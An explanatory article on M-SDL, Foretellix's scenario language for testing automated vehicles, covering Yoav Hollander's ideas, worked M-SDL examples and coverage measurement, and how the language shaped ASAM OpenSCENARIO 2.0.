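# M-SDL, Yoav Hollander and the ASAM OpenSCENARIO 2.0 standard

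## What is M-SDL, and how does it describe a driving test?

M-SDL (Measurable Scenario Description Language) is a programming language for describing the traffic situations in which engineers test automated vehicles (AVs) and advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) such as automatic braking. Foretellix, an Israeli company that makes testing software, developed it and published it under an open licence. The Association for Standardization of Automation and Measuring Systems (ASAM), an industry body, later drew on M-SDL for its own scenario language, OpenSCENARIO 2.0, released in July 2022.

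In driving tests, a scenario is a timed sequence of actions by cars, pedestrians and other actors. An engineer writes it as text, and a software tool turns the text into test runs on an execution platform, which can be a simulator, a hardware rig or a test track. The car whose driving software is being tested is called the vehicle under test, or the ego. In M-SDL code, it is named `dut`, for "device under test", a term from the chip industry.

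### Why engineers test with scenarios as well as road miles

Testing whether a car is safe just by driving it would take too many kilometres to be practical. In its concept document for OpenSCENARIO 2.0, ASAM called test-driving billions of kilometres an unachievable goal and predicted that simulation would take its place. A hundred cars driving day and night at 50 km/h would need about 23 years to cover one billion kilometres. Developers would change the software many times in those years, so the early kilometres would have tested a version no longer in use.

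Most kilometres are also uneventful. A team that wants to know how its car handles a truck pulling in front of it in heavy rain may wait months for that to happen on the road. With a scenario, the team can stage the encounter whenever it wants, repeat it with the same values after a software fix, and then change one value at a time. But somebody has to think of the situation first, and a simulator only approximates a road. Road driving is therefore still useful for finding situations that nobody had thought to write down.

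### One cut-in at three levels of detail

In a cut-in, another car passes the ego and moves into its lane. A *concrete* scenario fixes every value. For example, the other car starts 30 metres behind the ego in the left lane, driving at 90 km/h while the ego drives at 54 km/h. Four seconds later it is 10 metres ahead, and it takes 3 seconds to change lanes.

A *logical* scenario gives ranges instead. The ego drives at 30 to 70 km/h, the other car gets 5 to 15 metres ahead within 1 to 5 seconds, and the lane change takes 2 to 5 seconds. An *abstract* scenario specifies only the relations that must hold. Here, the other car must first be ahead of the ego in a neighbouring lane and then ahead of it in the same lane, but the speeds, the road and the side the other car starts on can vary.

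These three names appear in Foretellix's *ASAM OpenSCENARIO® DSL*, a product page about the later standard. The M-SDL manual, Foretellix's *Measurable Scenario Description Language Reference* (2020), uses only two of them, abstract and concrete. In the manual, a scenario is abstract when its values have ranges and concrete once a tool has set every value. The ranges above come from the manual's cut-in example, which mixes them with relations such as "ahead of the ego". M-SDL code often falls between logical and abstract scenarios.

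OpenSCENARIO 1.0, the XML format that ASAM was preparing while it planned version 2.0, described scenarios in concrete terms. ASAM called it low-level and meant mainly for simulation tools to read, and noted that people who write tests need something more abstract. Version 1.4.0 keeps the basic design, which ASAM (2026) describes as a storyboard of stories and acts. Inside an act, an event defines when something happens and an action defines what happens. For example, a vehicle changes lane once the gap reaches 20 metres. An author can also prescribe an exact trajectory, keep reusable manoeuvres in catalogues, and replace fixed numbers with parameters so that one file can be used for several runs. The format suits a test that has to play out the same way every time. It is clumsy for requesting *any* cut-in that a given road allows, because the author has to work out triggers and values that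 produce one.

### Hollander and the chip-testing language e

Yoav Hollander, Foretellix's co-founder and chief technology officer, worked on testing chip designs before he turned to driving. He developed the language e for that purpose in Israel in 1992, with help from Amos Noy, Yaron Kashai and Guy Mosenson, and in 1995 founded the company, later renamed Verisity, that sold it, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Yoav Hollander*. By July 2015 he was asking how the method behind e could extend to "complex socio-technical systems", in *Welcome to the Foretellix blog* (Hollander, 2015).

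That method was a reaction to how engineers tested chips in the early 1990s. They wrote long files of inputs by hand and fed them to the design one after another. In *Why Do We Need a Verification Language?*, teamspecman (2016) explains that an engineer using e instead writes a few rules about which inputs are legal, and a constraint solver (a program that searches for values satisfying all the rules at once) generates random inputs within them. The engineer then checks coverage, a record of which planned situations have been tested, and adds rules to steer the generator toward the gaps. A new rule can replace edits to hundreds of old tests. The post comes from the Specman team at Cadence, which now owns e's main tool and so has a reason to promote the language, but its account of the method matches the language's official standard. The engineering association IEEE adopted e as IEEE 1647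 in 2006, and the current edition (IEEE, 2019) lists generated test inputs and functional coverage among the language's central features.

M-SDL clearly resembles the e language when the two are compared side by side. The e forms below follow Cadence's *e Language Quick Reference* (2018), but the field names are illustrative.

| Purpose | In e | In M-SDL |
|---|---|---|
| Group related data | `struct packet { ... };` | `struct storm_data:` |
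| Add to an existing type | `extend packet { ... };` | `extend storm_data:` |
| Restrict a value | `keep soft size < 64;` | `keep(soft wind < 50kph)` |
| Name a moment in time | `event done;` | `event arrived` |
| Record a value for coverage | `cover done is { item size; };` | `cover(wind, unit: kph)` |
| Record combinations | `cross size, kind;` | `cover([wind, storm])` |

Earlier versions of M-SDL also borrowed e's keywords `like` and `when` for deriving one type from another, until Foretellix replaced them in July 2020. Unlike e, M-SDL uses Python-style indentation instead of braces, and its numbers have physical units, so dividing a distance by a time gives a speed. It also leaves step-by-step computation to functions written in other languages, including C++, Python and e itself.

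### The parts of the language

An M-SDL program describes *actors* and what they do. An actor combines data about something in the world with the scenarios it can perform. The built-in actors include `car`, `map`, `env` for the weather and time of day, and `dut` for the system under test. Each scenario belongs to an actor, so a car and a pedestrian can both have one called `turn`. Data with no behaviour, such as the details of a collision, goes into a struct.

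A *scenario* has fields for the things that may vary, and a `do` line that states the behaviour. Much of that behaviour uses the built-in scenario `drive`, which moves a car along a stretch of road. *Modifiers* shape the drive. `speed([10..15]kph)` sets an absolute speed range, while `speed([10..15]kph, faster_than: car2)` sets a range relative to another car's speed. Similar modifiers set lane and position. Each can apply throughout a phase or only at its start or end.

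*Constraints*, written with `keep`, limit the value of one field or relate the values of several. For example, `keep(lawful_driver => (current_speed <= legal_speed))` means that if the driver is lawful, the car stays within the speed limit. A hard constraint must hold, and two hard constraints that conflict produce an error. A soft constraint can be overridden without an error, which makes it useful for defaults. For instance, a soft constraint sets a truck's top speed to 120 km/h, and a test that needs a slower truck can set a lower figure.

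An *event* marks a point in time, as in `event deep_snow is (snow_depth > 15cm)`. Every scenario automatically has events for its start, end and failure. Other parts of the program can wait for these events or record data when they occur, using `cover` for coverage data.

Operators combine small scenarios into larger ones. `serial` runs them one after another. `parallel` starts them together, and the phase ends when all of them have ended or when a set duration runs out. `one_of` chooses one at random from a list. `mix` overlays scenarios, such as a cut-in and a rainstorm, and the first scenario listed sets the time and context for the rest. Foretellix's manual is slightly inconsistent about `mix`. It gives "no constraint" on overlap as the default, but illustrates the default with rain that begins and ends exactly with the cut-in. It is therefore safer to set the overlap explicitly when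 timing matters.

Foretellix calls M-SDL "mostly declarative". In a declarative language, ASAM explains, the author describes what should happen but not how to bring it about. For example, an M-SDL author writes that a car is 5 to 15 metres ahead at the end of a phase, and the tool works out the acceleration needed. This is also why the same description can be used both to cause a situation and to detect it in a recorded run. The language is only "mostly" declarative because authors can also give instructions in order, using features such as `if`, `repeat`, `wait` and calls to outside functions.

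The remaining piece is `extend`. Suppose a simulator can model the weight of a car but the library's `car` type has no such field. A tester writes this in a separate file:

```
extend car:
    weight: weight
    keep(weight in [900..3000]kg)
```

When the tool compiles a test that imports the file, every car in that test gains a weight. The library file and tests that do not import the extension are unchanged. Ordinary inheritance would create a new type beside the old one, and each scenario that uses `car` would have to be edited to use the new type. Scenarios can also be extended. An added `do` runs after the original behaviour, while `do only` replaces it. The drawback is that readers cannot tell what a `car` contains in a given test from its original definition alone.

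### An overtaking test, worked through

The following scenario uses the syntax of the July 2020 manual. Another car, called `passer`, comes up behind the ego, passes it on either side, moves in front of it and may then slow down.

```
scenario dut.overtaken:
    passer: car
    side: av_side            # left or right
    road: path
    path_min_driving_lanes(road, 2)

    do serial():
        pull_out: parallel(duration: [2..4]s):
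            dut.car.drive(road) with:
                speed([50..80]kph)
            passer.drive(road, adjust: true) with:
                position([20..40]m, behind: dut.car, at: start)
                lane(same_as: dut.car, at: start)
                lane(side_of: dut.car, side: side, at: end)
        go_past: parallel(duration: [3..8]s):
            dut.car.drive(road)
            passer.drive(road) with:
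                speed([10..30]kph, faster_than: dut.car)
                lane(side_of: dut.car, side: side)
                position([10..20]m, behind: dut.car, at: start)
                position([5..15]m, ahead_of: dut.car, at: end)
        move_in: parallel(duration: [2..4]s):
            dut.car.drive(road)
            passer.drive(road) with:
                lane(same_as: dut.car, at: end)
                speed([-25..10]kph, faster_than: dut.car, at: end)
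```

To run it, a tester extends the program's one automatic scenario, `top.main`, with a map and the line `do overtaken()`. The tool then has to find a value for everything left open, and it cannot draw each value separately. Consider the middle phase. The passer must gain its starting gap plus its finishing lead on the ego, which comes to between 15 and 35 metres. If both cars hold steady speeds, and leaving the length of the cars aside, that gain equals the speed difference multiplied by the duration:

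speed difference × duration = distance behind at the start + distance ahead at the end

A difference of 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second) is within its range, and so is a duration of 8 seconds. Together they would carry the passer 67 metres, far too many. At the other extreme, 10 km/h for 3 seconds yields only 8 metres. The solver has to discard both pairs and keep combinations like these:

| Side | Speed difference | Behind at start | Ahead at end | Duration of passing |
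|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 18 km/h (5 m/s) | 15 m | 10 m | 5 s |
| Right | 10.8 km/h (3 m/s) | 11 m | 7 m | 6 s |
| Left | 28.8 km/h (8 m/s) | 17 m | 15 m | 4 s |

Each row is the core of a different concrete test, and there is no practical limit to the number of tests. The other phases add more conditions. A car's speed and position at the end of one phase must equal those at the start of the next, so the passer must already be faster than the ego when `pull_out` ends. The road also limits the choices. If the side is left, the ego cannot be in the leftmost lane, and the tool may only choose stretches of the map that have two driving lanes and are long enough for all three phases. Every test also has a seed, a number that starts the random generation. An engineer can replay a failure by running the same test with the same seed, which produces the same values, or use a new seed to get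 a new variant.

A tester who wants one exact case can add constraints from outside the scenario, such as `keep(it.go_past.duration == 5s)`, without editing it. It is easier to write too few constraints than too many. The solver can choose anything the scenario does not rule out, so without the first `position` line it could start the passer *in front of* the ego in the same lane, let it drop back, and only then send it past. Tests produced this way are sometimes useful ones that nobody had planned and sometimes nonsense.

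The ego is harder to control than the other actors because its own software drives it. The tool can plan for a speed of 50 to 80 km/h, but the ego may brake halfway through, and by default a broken constraint can end the run before the overtaking is complete. Foretellix therefore added a `gen_mode` setting to the July 2020 version, which lets users apply a constraint during planning but not during the run.

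### Counting what the tests have covered

After a few hundred runs the tester needs to know what they amounted to. A useful measure for overtaking is time to collision, the time two cars would take to hit each other if neither changed speed. If the passer is 9 metres ahead and the ego is closing on it at 4 metres per second, the figure is 2.25 seconds, or 2,250 milliseconds. The lowest value in a run shows how close the encounter came. ASAM uses this measure in its concept document, together with the side of the overtaking, and the same idea fits the scenario above:

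```
extend car:
    def lowest_ttc_to(other: car): time is external.cpp("lowest_ttc_to", "libttc.so")

extend dut.overtaken:
    !min_ttc:= sample(dut.car.lowest_ttc_to(passer), @end)
    cover(side)
    cover(min_ttc, unit: ms, range: [0..3000], every: 100)
    cover([side, min_ttc])
```

The opening lines declare a function that the tester would write in C++. The exclamation mark stops the tool from generating `min_ttc` in advance, since its value only exists once the run is over. Steps of 100 milliseconds divide the range from 0 to 3,000 into 30 intervals, which the manual calls buckets. The last line crosses these with the two sides, left and right, for 60 combinations. The run with 2,250 milliseconds and an overtaking on the left fills one of them.

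If every combination were equally likely, filling all 60 buckets at random would take about 280 runs on average, because later runs mostly land in buckets that are already full. Adding the ego's speed, divided into 12 steps, makes 720 combinations and raises the average to more than 5,000 runs. Real combinations are far from equally likely, so testers steer the generator with extra constraints.

An empty combination, or coverage hole, means that no completed run has produced that case, and the tester has to find out why. If "right, 300 to 400 milliseconds" is empty, there may have been too few runs, or the map may have hardly any road where a car can pass on the right. The ego may also brake early and never let another car come so close, which would be good news. However, M-SDL records no coverage for a scenario that fails partway, so the combination could also be empty because several runs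 broke off during a close pass. Once testers know the reason, they can add a constraint that makes close passes on the right more frequent, or remove the combination from the plan if it cannot occur. Foretellix's *Expressing More Scenario Needs with the New M-SDL 20.7 Release* gives the example of a vehicle that will only operate below a certain speed, whose testers can drop the faster buckets by extension without changing the shared library.

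Filling all 60 buckets would show that the tests had covered every kind of encounter, but not that the ego had handled any of them well. Foretellix's manual distinguishes coverage, which records how well engineers tested the vehicle, from measures of how well the vehicle performed, such as minimum time to collision, which are collected with a second command, `record`. The same number can serve both purposes. A run with a time to collision of 50 milliseconds fills a bucket that the tester wanted filled, and it may also be a near-crash that was the ego's fault.

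Even good performance in every bucket would leave many situations untested. One run represents a whole interval of 100 milliseconds and every value of anything the tester did not cross, such as rain, a worn road or a truck in place of a car. Situations that nobody described have no bucket, so they do not show up as gaps in coverage. ASAM also warns that the same XML scenario may not give the same result on different simulators. Given these limits, Foretellix overstates what coverage shows when its glossary defines a coverage goal as the percentage of runs that must execute successfully before one may declare the tested behaviour safe. By the manual's own definitions, a scenario succeeds when the planned situation takes place, even if the ego drives badly throughout.

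## Why did Hollander want the industry to share one scenario language?

Hollander was writing about OpenSCENARIO by July 2017, more than two years before Foretellix opened M-SDL. At a vehicle-testing symposium in Stuttgart, a BMW speaker had said that his company could find no suitable framework for managing tests and had built its own. Many simulator vendors also had their own ways of describing scenarios. In the Foretellix blog post *What’s new in AV verification* (2017), Hollander reported that some people doubted OpenSCENARIO would survive. He thought the need for a vendor-neutral format was clear and called OpenSCENARIO a step in the right direction.

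Six months later he had a clearer idea of what was missing. Pegasus, a German project on approving automated driving functions, proposed OpenSCENARIO as an intermediate format. A tool would generate a concrete test and pass it to a simulator or test track as a file. Hollander liked the format in that role. But in Foretellix's *How to write AV scenarios (and some notes about Pegasus)* (2018), he argued that Pegasus's overall approach would mostly find "expected" bugs, whose causes engineers already suspect, such as weak brakes. He worried more about programming errors and "spec bugs", which arise when designers never thought of a situation.

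One of Hollander's examples is a car whose front cameras fail just before a junction. It has to find a safe place to stop, but its lidar, which measures distances with laser light, cannot detect the colour of a traffic light. Separate tests of yellow lights and sensor failures could both miss the problem, while a test that combined them might find it. He therefore wanted general scenarios and a tool that could mix them and choose what to do next during the test.

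### What he asked ASAM for

Vires, the company that created OpenSCENARIO, gave the format to ASAM, which held a kick-off workshop in Kaiserslautern, Germany, on 13 November 2018. About 130 people took part, in person or online. Hollander told them the language should be concise, composable, measurable and portable. In M-SDL, operators such as `mix` make scenarios composable, and `cover` makes them measurable. He explained portability in December 2018, in Foretellix's *Bridging AV verification and AV regulation*, by listing five things that should be able to change while the scenario stayed the same. The last column applies his list to the overtaking test described earlier.

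| Portable across | What changes | In the overtaking test |
|---|---|---|
| Execution platforms | The simulator or test track | The passer is a simulated car or a real one on a track |
| Test configurations | How much of the ego the test includes | The ego's planning software receives a list of nearby objects, or the ego has to detect them from simulated sensor signals |
| ODDs (operational design domains, the conditions a vehicle is designed for) | Roads, weather, national rules | The test moves to a country that drives on the left |
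| Stakeholders | Who uses the scenario | A supplier, a carmaker and a regulator run the same file |
| Usage modes | How much the tool may choose | The tool picks random values, or the tester fixes them |

Sharing scenarios between stakeholders is much harder than offering both random and fixed values. A single good tool can do the latter, but sharing only works if tools from different companies agree on what a scenario means. Participants at the workshop told Hollander that portability was highly desirable but pretty hard to achieve. He still came away cautiously optimistic. He saw a rough consensus, though not unanimous, that abstract scenarios needed a proper object-oriented language, and speakers from Daimler and BMW had asked for something similar.

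The following May, Hollander told Verpraet (2019), in *AVT Expo Interview*, that scenarios could be used not only by carmakers, suppliers and regulators but also by insurers, local governments and even the public. He said a common language would let them compare the results of independent tests, and would help a company's simulation team hand work to its road-test team. He called the existing initiatives "a bit disjointed". Six years later, *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) still described the huge body of research on testing as fragmented.

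A shared language helps, for example, when a carmaker buys its driving software from a supplier. The supplier may have tested the software extensively, but on different sensors and a car that handles differently. Hollander (2025) argued in *Spec bugs* that the carmaker therefore has to test it again, and that the supplier should ideally ship a complete test environment with the software. If the two companies use different scenario languages, the carmaker has to translate the tests before it can extend them.

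### Shared libraries and readable code

Hollander also wanted companies to share the scenarios themselves. In January 2018 he proposed that an independent body keep a public catalogue covering every bug that anyone had found or imagined. If somebody asked how an automated car should react to an approaching tsunami, the body would add a general scenario for advancing natural phenomena, which could also cover a mudslide. Scenarios could also come from accidents. Brad Templeton, who also blogged about the 2017 symposium, had pointed out to him that US rules at the time required test teams to publish their incidents. With a common format, every team could test its own car against all the published incidents.

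By 2019, Hollander thought companies might pool or donate their libraries. Their incentives are mixed, since a good library is expensive to build and sharing it helps competitors. A shared language removes the need for translation, but it does not give a company a reason to share.

A shared language also has to be readable. When Foretellix opened M-SDL in September 2019, Hollander wrote that perhaps the hardest tradeoff had been between readability and power. Some of the professionals who would read the language were not programmers, yet it had to express scenarios that nobody had imagined. ASAM's concept group likewise wanted driving experts to be able to write and review scenarios without special tools, and computers to be able to interpret them precisely.

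M-SDL seems easier to read than to write. A traffic expert can follow a line that puts one car 10 to 20 metres behind another, but noticing that a constraint is missing takes more training. Hollander judged that M-SDL met both goals, but he was assessing his own company's language and invited readers to disagree.

Hollander appears to have written little about the ASAM standard since its release in 2022. According to the author's note on his June 2025 post about AI safety (Hollander, 2025), he led the creation of three testing standards, including OpenSCENARIO DSL, the current name of the 2.x language. His *Spec bugs* slides from October 2025 repeat part of the argument for the standard, though they do not discuss the standard itself. He argues that even when AI helps to write tests, engineers should store the scenarios rather than the prompts that produced them, because scenarios are a format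 engineers trust.

### One framework for carmakers and regulators

A carmaker tests in order to find bugs, and a regulator tests in order to decide whether a car may be sold or used. Hollander wanted one framework for both. In his December 2018 post he described a wide range of opinion on what regulators should require, from 50 to 100 tightly scripted physical tests up to the carmaker's entire testing effort. He then compared two options:

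- The carmaker runs about 100 specific scenarios on a test track and 10,000 in simulation.
- The carmaker does the same, but also shows the regulator the coverage from the billion or so scenario runs it made for its own purposes. The regulator can audit the test plan, the coverage reports and individual runs picked at random.

He preferred the second option. The numbers only illustrate the difference in scale, and he told readers not to take them too seriously. If a fault appears in one run out of a million, ten thousand randomly chosen runs would have about a 1% chance of showing it, while a billion would show it about a thousand times. Companies can also tune a car to pass a small set of published tests without making it safer elsewhere, and a set that never changes cannot reveal a danger that its writers overlooked.

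His preferred option also has a weakness, because the regulator would depend on evidence that the carmaker produced. Random audits would help to catch false records, but they would do less about a test plan that left out an awkward area from the start. The public catalogue is important to his argument because a regulator could compare the carmaker's plan with a list that the carmaker had not written. Hollander accepted that a joint framework would be hard to build. For example, carmakers often want to measure what happens inside their software, which regulators will normally want to ignore.

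He also thought that the *safety case*, rather than test results, should be the top level of the evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For example, a garage might remount a camera slightly out of position. The test plan should include runs with the camera off by various amounts within a set tolerance. The safety case should also include what simulations cannot supply, namely the contract with the garage, the procedures that keep the camera within that tolerance, and the reasons for thinking that these are enough.

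A UN regulation that takes effect in January 2027 comes close to his preferred option. According to Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, assessors will check whether the combined coverage from simulation, track and road tests supports the claims in the carmaker's safety case. Foretellix sells tools for producing this evidence, so it has an interest in reading the rules this way. The paragraphs Foretellix quotes don't require a particular scenario language.

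### Why two runs are rarely identical

Hollander thought that comparing cars by giving them all exactly the same test was impractical beyond a few simple cases. It would require the tools that create the scenario, the other road users during the run, and the simulators to behave identically everywhere.

A car approaching on a fixed path can arrive in the wrong place because different egos may react to it differently. Some simulators also use machine learning to make other road users drive naturally, so a tool can instruct a car to try to turn left soon but cannot make it turn at an exact moment. A simulator could offer a simpler mode in which cars follow commands exactly, but testers who relied on it would lose much of what makes the simulator useful.

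Even a single simulator may not produce the same run twice. In Foretellix's *Stuttgart impressions* (2018), Hollander gave the example of ROS, an open-source framework for robot software, used with the Gazebo simulator. ROS runs its components as separate processes, and the Linux operating system schedules them on the processor, so their timing can shift between runs.

Hollander wanted exact repetition within one simulation setup but thought it unrealistic across different simulators and vehicles. A chip company, he explained, may run hundreds of thousands of simulations over a weekend. Software groups the failures by probable cause, then repeats one from each group with full logging so that engineers can study it on Monday. If the repeat runs differently, the engineers may never see the bug, and they can't tell whether a repair worked or the test just took a different course. For ROS, he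 suggested a scheduler that uses the test's seed to decide the order of events.

ASAM could have tried to enforce agreement between tools through a reference implementation, a model tool whose behaviour the others would have to match. Hollander wrote that at the workshop this was a "hot potato" nobody wanted to own.

### Dual interpretation

Hollander proposed standardising how tools *detect* a scenario while leaving them free to choose how they *cause* it. He called this dual interpretation. A tool can read a scenario actively, as something to try to bring about, or passively, as a description for recognising from a run that the scenario took place. Every platform should give the same answer about whether a scenario happened and with which values, even if the events leading up to it were different.

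In 2017, Hollander compared a driving log to a text and a scenario to a search pattern. If a car passes three others, the log might match "overtakes N cars" once, with N equal to 3, or "overtakes one car" three times, depending on the definitions in the library. Companies that agreed only on a log format could still count different things, so they also need common scenario definitions.

Formally, a scenario defines a set of possible runs. Detecting a scenario means checking whether a given run belongs to the set, and generating one means trying to produce a run that does. ASAM's standard also treats scenarios this way. ASAM's *List of figures* includes a diagram of the set of traces, or possible runs, that an OpenSCENARIO model accepts.

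Suppose two simulators run the overtaking test. In one, the passing phase takes 5 seconds and the passer finishes 10 metres ahead. In the other, it takes 6 seconds and the passer finishes 7 metres ahead. Both runs count as overtaking if they meet the other conditions, and the coverage record lists each run's values. If the ego speeds up and the passer never gets ahead, the run does not count as overtaking, even without a crash.

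Foretellix later gave an example of what can happen without such a check. In a recorded drive, another car cuts in about 10 metres ahead of the ego, which is travelling at 60 km/h. Engineers turn the recording into a regular test. A later version of the software drives the same stretch at 80 km/h, so the other car now changes lanes behind the ego. The software handles this correctly, so the test passes even though it no longer tests a cut-in.

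The passive reading also works on recordings of real traffic, where the events have already happened and a scenario can't cause them. Foretellix used scenarios written in OpenSCENARIO DSL to search PandaSet, a public collection of drives in and around San Francisco. In one drive, the company found the ego vehicle following another vehicle, crossing a junction with a person present and yielding to another vehicle.

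### What dual interpretation leaves open

ASAM's position in 2022 supports Hollander's view that identical runs are impractical. In notes published with version 2.0, ASAM says that neither version of OpenSCENARIO guarantees exact reproduction across tools, because too much depends on how each tool works. The more abstract a scenario is, the less likely another user is to arrive at the same test. ASAM's *Scenario abstraction* says that the tool still determines the actual trajectories even if the author fixes every attribute. According to ASAM, the standard is meant for exchanging and reusing scenarios.

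ASAM's *Workflows for test engineers* describes a weaker form of portability than Hollander asked for. It aims for tests on different platforms to be "as close as possible to each other". In another workflow, a company receives an OpenSCENARIO file from a different company, and an engineer checks the file against the recipient's database and rewrites it before importing it. So even with a shared language, someone may have to adapt the file by hand.

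Detection can also vary between companies. Before Foretellix searches a log, its software removes sensor noise and objects that were never there, and the search uses settings such as a one-metre tolerance for deciding which lane a car is in. Two companies that clean the same recording differently could disagree about whether a cut-in took place. Some situations, such as a pedestrian hesitating, are also hard to define formally, and in his 2025 slides Hollander suggests using AI models to recognise them. Foretellix is taking a similar approach to the cut-in that moved behind the ego. It found that writing formal rules for each recorded test did not scale, so an engineer describes the test's purpose in plain English and an AI system judges whether the run achieved it.

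The hardest problem is comparing two vehicles. Suppose car A slows as the passer draws level, and the passer moves in 15 metres ahead. Car B holds its speed, and the passer moves in 5 metres ahead. Both gaps are within the overtaking test's range, so both runs count as the same scenario. If the passer then drives 2 metres per second slower than the car it passed, A has 7.5 seconds before a collision and B has 2.5. Car A looks safer, and its careful driving may be the reason. But if the simulator's passer left more room in A's run, the difference is not evidence about A. Dual interpretation establishes that both cars met an overtaking vehicle, and the record shows how close it came, but neither shows which car handled the situation better.

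More runs help only if both cars face a similar mix of starting conditions. In coverage-driven testing they usually won't, because each company aims its tests at gaps in its own coverage and places where it expects bugs. Hollander wrote in January 2018 that test distributions designed to find bugs are not so good for estimating how often failures occur. A regulator could therefore learn from a carmaker's billion runs how widely the company had searched for problems, but not whether its car was safer than a competitor's. To rank the two cars, the regulator would have to prescribe the starting conditions and how often to run each one, which would bring back part of the fixed test set that Hollander considered inadequate.

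## How did M-SDL enter OpenSCENARIO 2.0, and how much of it remained?

When ASAM began planning OpenSCENARIO 2.0 in January 2019, it had not yet decided to create a programming language. The language it released in July 2022 shares most of M-SDL's keywords, one of its worked examples and a few sentences of its manual. ASAM left out several M-SDL operators and added a formal definition of what a scenario means.

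### From workshop to concept paper

ASAM held a proposal workshop on 17 and 18 January 2019, two months after the meeting in Kaiserslautern. According to ASAM's *OpenSCENARIO Concept Project*, users of the format had chosen twelve features for further work, including traffic and driver models, weather and the replay of recorded drives. A more abstract way to describe manoeuvres was second on the list. ASAM was still weighing a domain-specific language (DSL), a programming language built for one field, against a general-purpose language with an added interface for driving.

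About 40 companies and institutes joined the concept project that followed, which ASAM scheduled for April to October 2019.

Foretellix opened M-SDL on 23 September 2019, near the end of that schedule. Foretellix (2019) announced that anyone could download version 0.9 of the specification and that the company had contributed the language's concepts to ASAM. In the company's blog post about the release, Hollander thanked members of the ASAM concept project for helping to shape M-SDL and said he expected the language to keep changing as the work with ASAM continued.

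Foretellix kept its copyright in the M-SDL manual but let others use, change and redistribute it under the Apache 2.0 licence. Both ASAM and Foretellix have loosely described M-SDL as being in the "public domain", although nobody holds the copyright in a public-domain work. The difference was small for a competitor, because the Apache licence also allows commercial use.

In spring 2020, ASAM published its concept paper summarising the work of about 90 contributors. By then it had settled on a declarative DSL that would allow dual interpretation. ASAM illustrated the idea with M-SDL code, including an overtaking test, coverage of the time to collision and an `extend` statement that gives every car a weight. In a disclaimer near the front, ASAM explained that the code was there to help readers understand the concepts, and that the language "does not reflect on the final format of the standard".

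Foretellix (2020) presented this more favourably in its press release of 22 April, which quoted the concept paper at some length but left out the disclaimer. The company also stated that all the paper's DSL examples were in M-SDL. This is nearly true, but one example, of a motorcycle cutting in on a car, uses a `direction` modifier that the M-SDL manual does not list.

### Who did the work

Gil Amid, a co-founder of Foretellix, led the concept project. At an online workshop on 26 March 2020 he gave the overview, and people from four other companies presented the technical parts. ASAM (2020) lists them:

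- Florian Bock of Audi on use cases
- Jakob Kaths of Vector on the domain model, the standard's library of vehicles, roads and actions
- Pierre Mai of PMSF on the language concepts
- Justyna Zander of NVIDIA on measurement and success criteria

So even the design of the language, where M-SDL mattered most, had a spokesman from outside Foretellix.

The participants next had to elect a leader for the development project. Each company that committed staff time had one vote, though ASAM planned to adjust the weight of votes from companies that committed far more or less time than the rest. Amid was the only candidate at the time of the workshop.

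Amid very probably won the leadership of the development project. ASAM's page on the project does not name the leader, but it lists Foretellix first among participants who are otherwise in almost alphabetical order. Foretellix also comes first in ASAM's list for the concept project, which Amid led, and the company describes itself as leading the standard's development. By 2026 Amid was a member of ASAM's technical steering committee, according to the Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo's *Speakers* page. Hollander's author's note credits him with leading the creation of OpenSCENARIO DSL, but this therefore seems to refer to his part in the ideas rather than a formal post at ASAM.

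### From concept paper to release

The development project started in June 2020 and had more than 100 participants in five groups by November. ASAM (2020) reported on 6 November that the language group had drafted the basic types but had not started on the surface syntax, the words and punctuation that scenario authors type. The group could therefore still have chosen a language that looked nothing like M-SDL. M-SDL was one of nine sources for the domain model, alongside OpenSCENARIO 1.0, the CARLA simulator and several British and international standards.

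ASAM had hoped to release the standard in the second quarter of 2021 but missed that target by about a year. It first issued a public release candidate, which companies could test until the end of March 2022, and promised no major changes before the final version. ASAM and Foretellix's *ASAM OpenScenario® 2.0.0 is out; what’s next?* both date the release of version 2.0.0 to 20 July 2022. ASAM's project page gives 20 June, which appears to be an error.

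### What the two languages share

Of the 52 keywords in the M-SDL manual of July 2020, 36 are also keywords in the current edition of ASAM's *7.2 Language structure and syntax*. That count overstates the resemblance a little, because it includes words such as `import` and `true` that many programming languages use. The more distinctive matches are `actor`, `scenario`, `modifier`, `keep`, `cover`, `extend`, `do`, `serial`, `parallel` and `one_of`, which have broadly the same functions in both languages. Both languages also have `drive` and the modifiers `speed`, `lane` and `position`.

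Many of the remaining differences are small changes of spelling:

| Purpose | M-SDL, July 2020 | OpenSCENARIO DSL |
|---|---|---|
| Give a range of speeds | `speed([50..80]kph)` | `speed([50kph..80kph])` |
| Declare a value that is only known during the run | `!min_ttc: time` | `var min_ttc: time` |
| List named values | `type side: [left, right]` | `enum side: [left, right]` |
| Set a value that others can override | `keep(soft limit == 120kph)` | `keep(default limit == 120kph)` |

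The change in the last row is more substantive than it looks. M-SDL had both `soft` and `default`. A hard constraint overrode a soft one whenever the two conflicted, even indirectly, but it overrode a default only if both were on the same field. ASAM kept only `default` and added `remove_default` so that an author can explicitly cancel a default.

The two manuals also share text. In M-SDL's introduction, a passage on measurement ends with a sentence saying that once you have set goals, "you can easily identify scenarios that require more testing". That sentence reappears word for word in ASAM's *7.1 Introduction*, which also mentions controlling the overlap of scenarios in a "scenario mix", although the standard has no `mix` operator.

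### What became of the missing operators

Six M-SDL operators are missing from the standard's keywords: `mix`, `match`, `multi_match`, `first_of`, `repeat` and `try`. They were already missing from the 2022 edition of ASAM's *7.2 Language structure and syntax*. The word `if` remains, but it only attaches a condition to an event and no longer chooses between scenarios. ASAM's concept paper still listed `if` and `repeat` among the ways to combine phases, so the project must have dropped these uses between 2020 and 2022.

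A missing keyword does not always mean a missing ability:

| M-SDL operator | What it does | Nearest equivalent in the standard's grammar |
|---|---|---|
| `mix` | Overlays scenarios and controls how they overlap | `parallel` with an overlap setting |
| `first_of` | Runs scenarios together until one of them ends | `until`, in simple cases |
| `if` with `else` | Chooses a scenario according to a condition | `one_of` with a constraint on each branch |
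| `match`, `multi_match` | Watch for a scenario during the run and react to it | Events, for simple conditions |
| `repeat` | Runs a sequence several times | None, so the author writes out each repetition |
| `try` | Runs a fallback if a scenario fails | None |

Of these, ASAM kept almost all of `mix`. M-SDL offered six kinds of overlap, and ASAM's *7.6 Semantics* gives `parallel` the same six plus two more, along with M-SDL's settings for how far apart the scenarios may start and end. The first scenario in the list is still the primary one. ASAM also resolved the M-SDL manual's inconsistency about the default by having all the scenarios start together and letting them end at different times unless otherwise specified.

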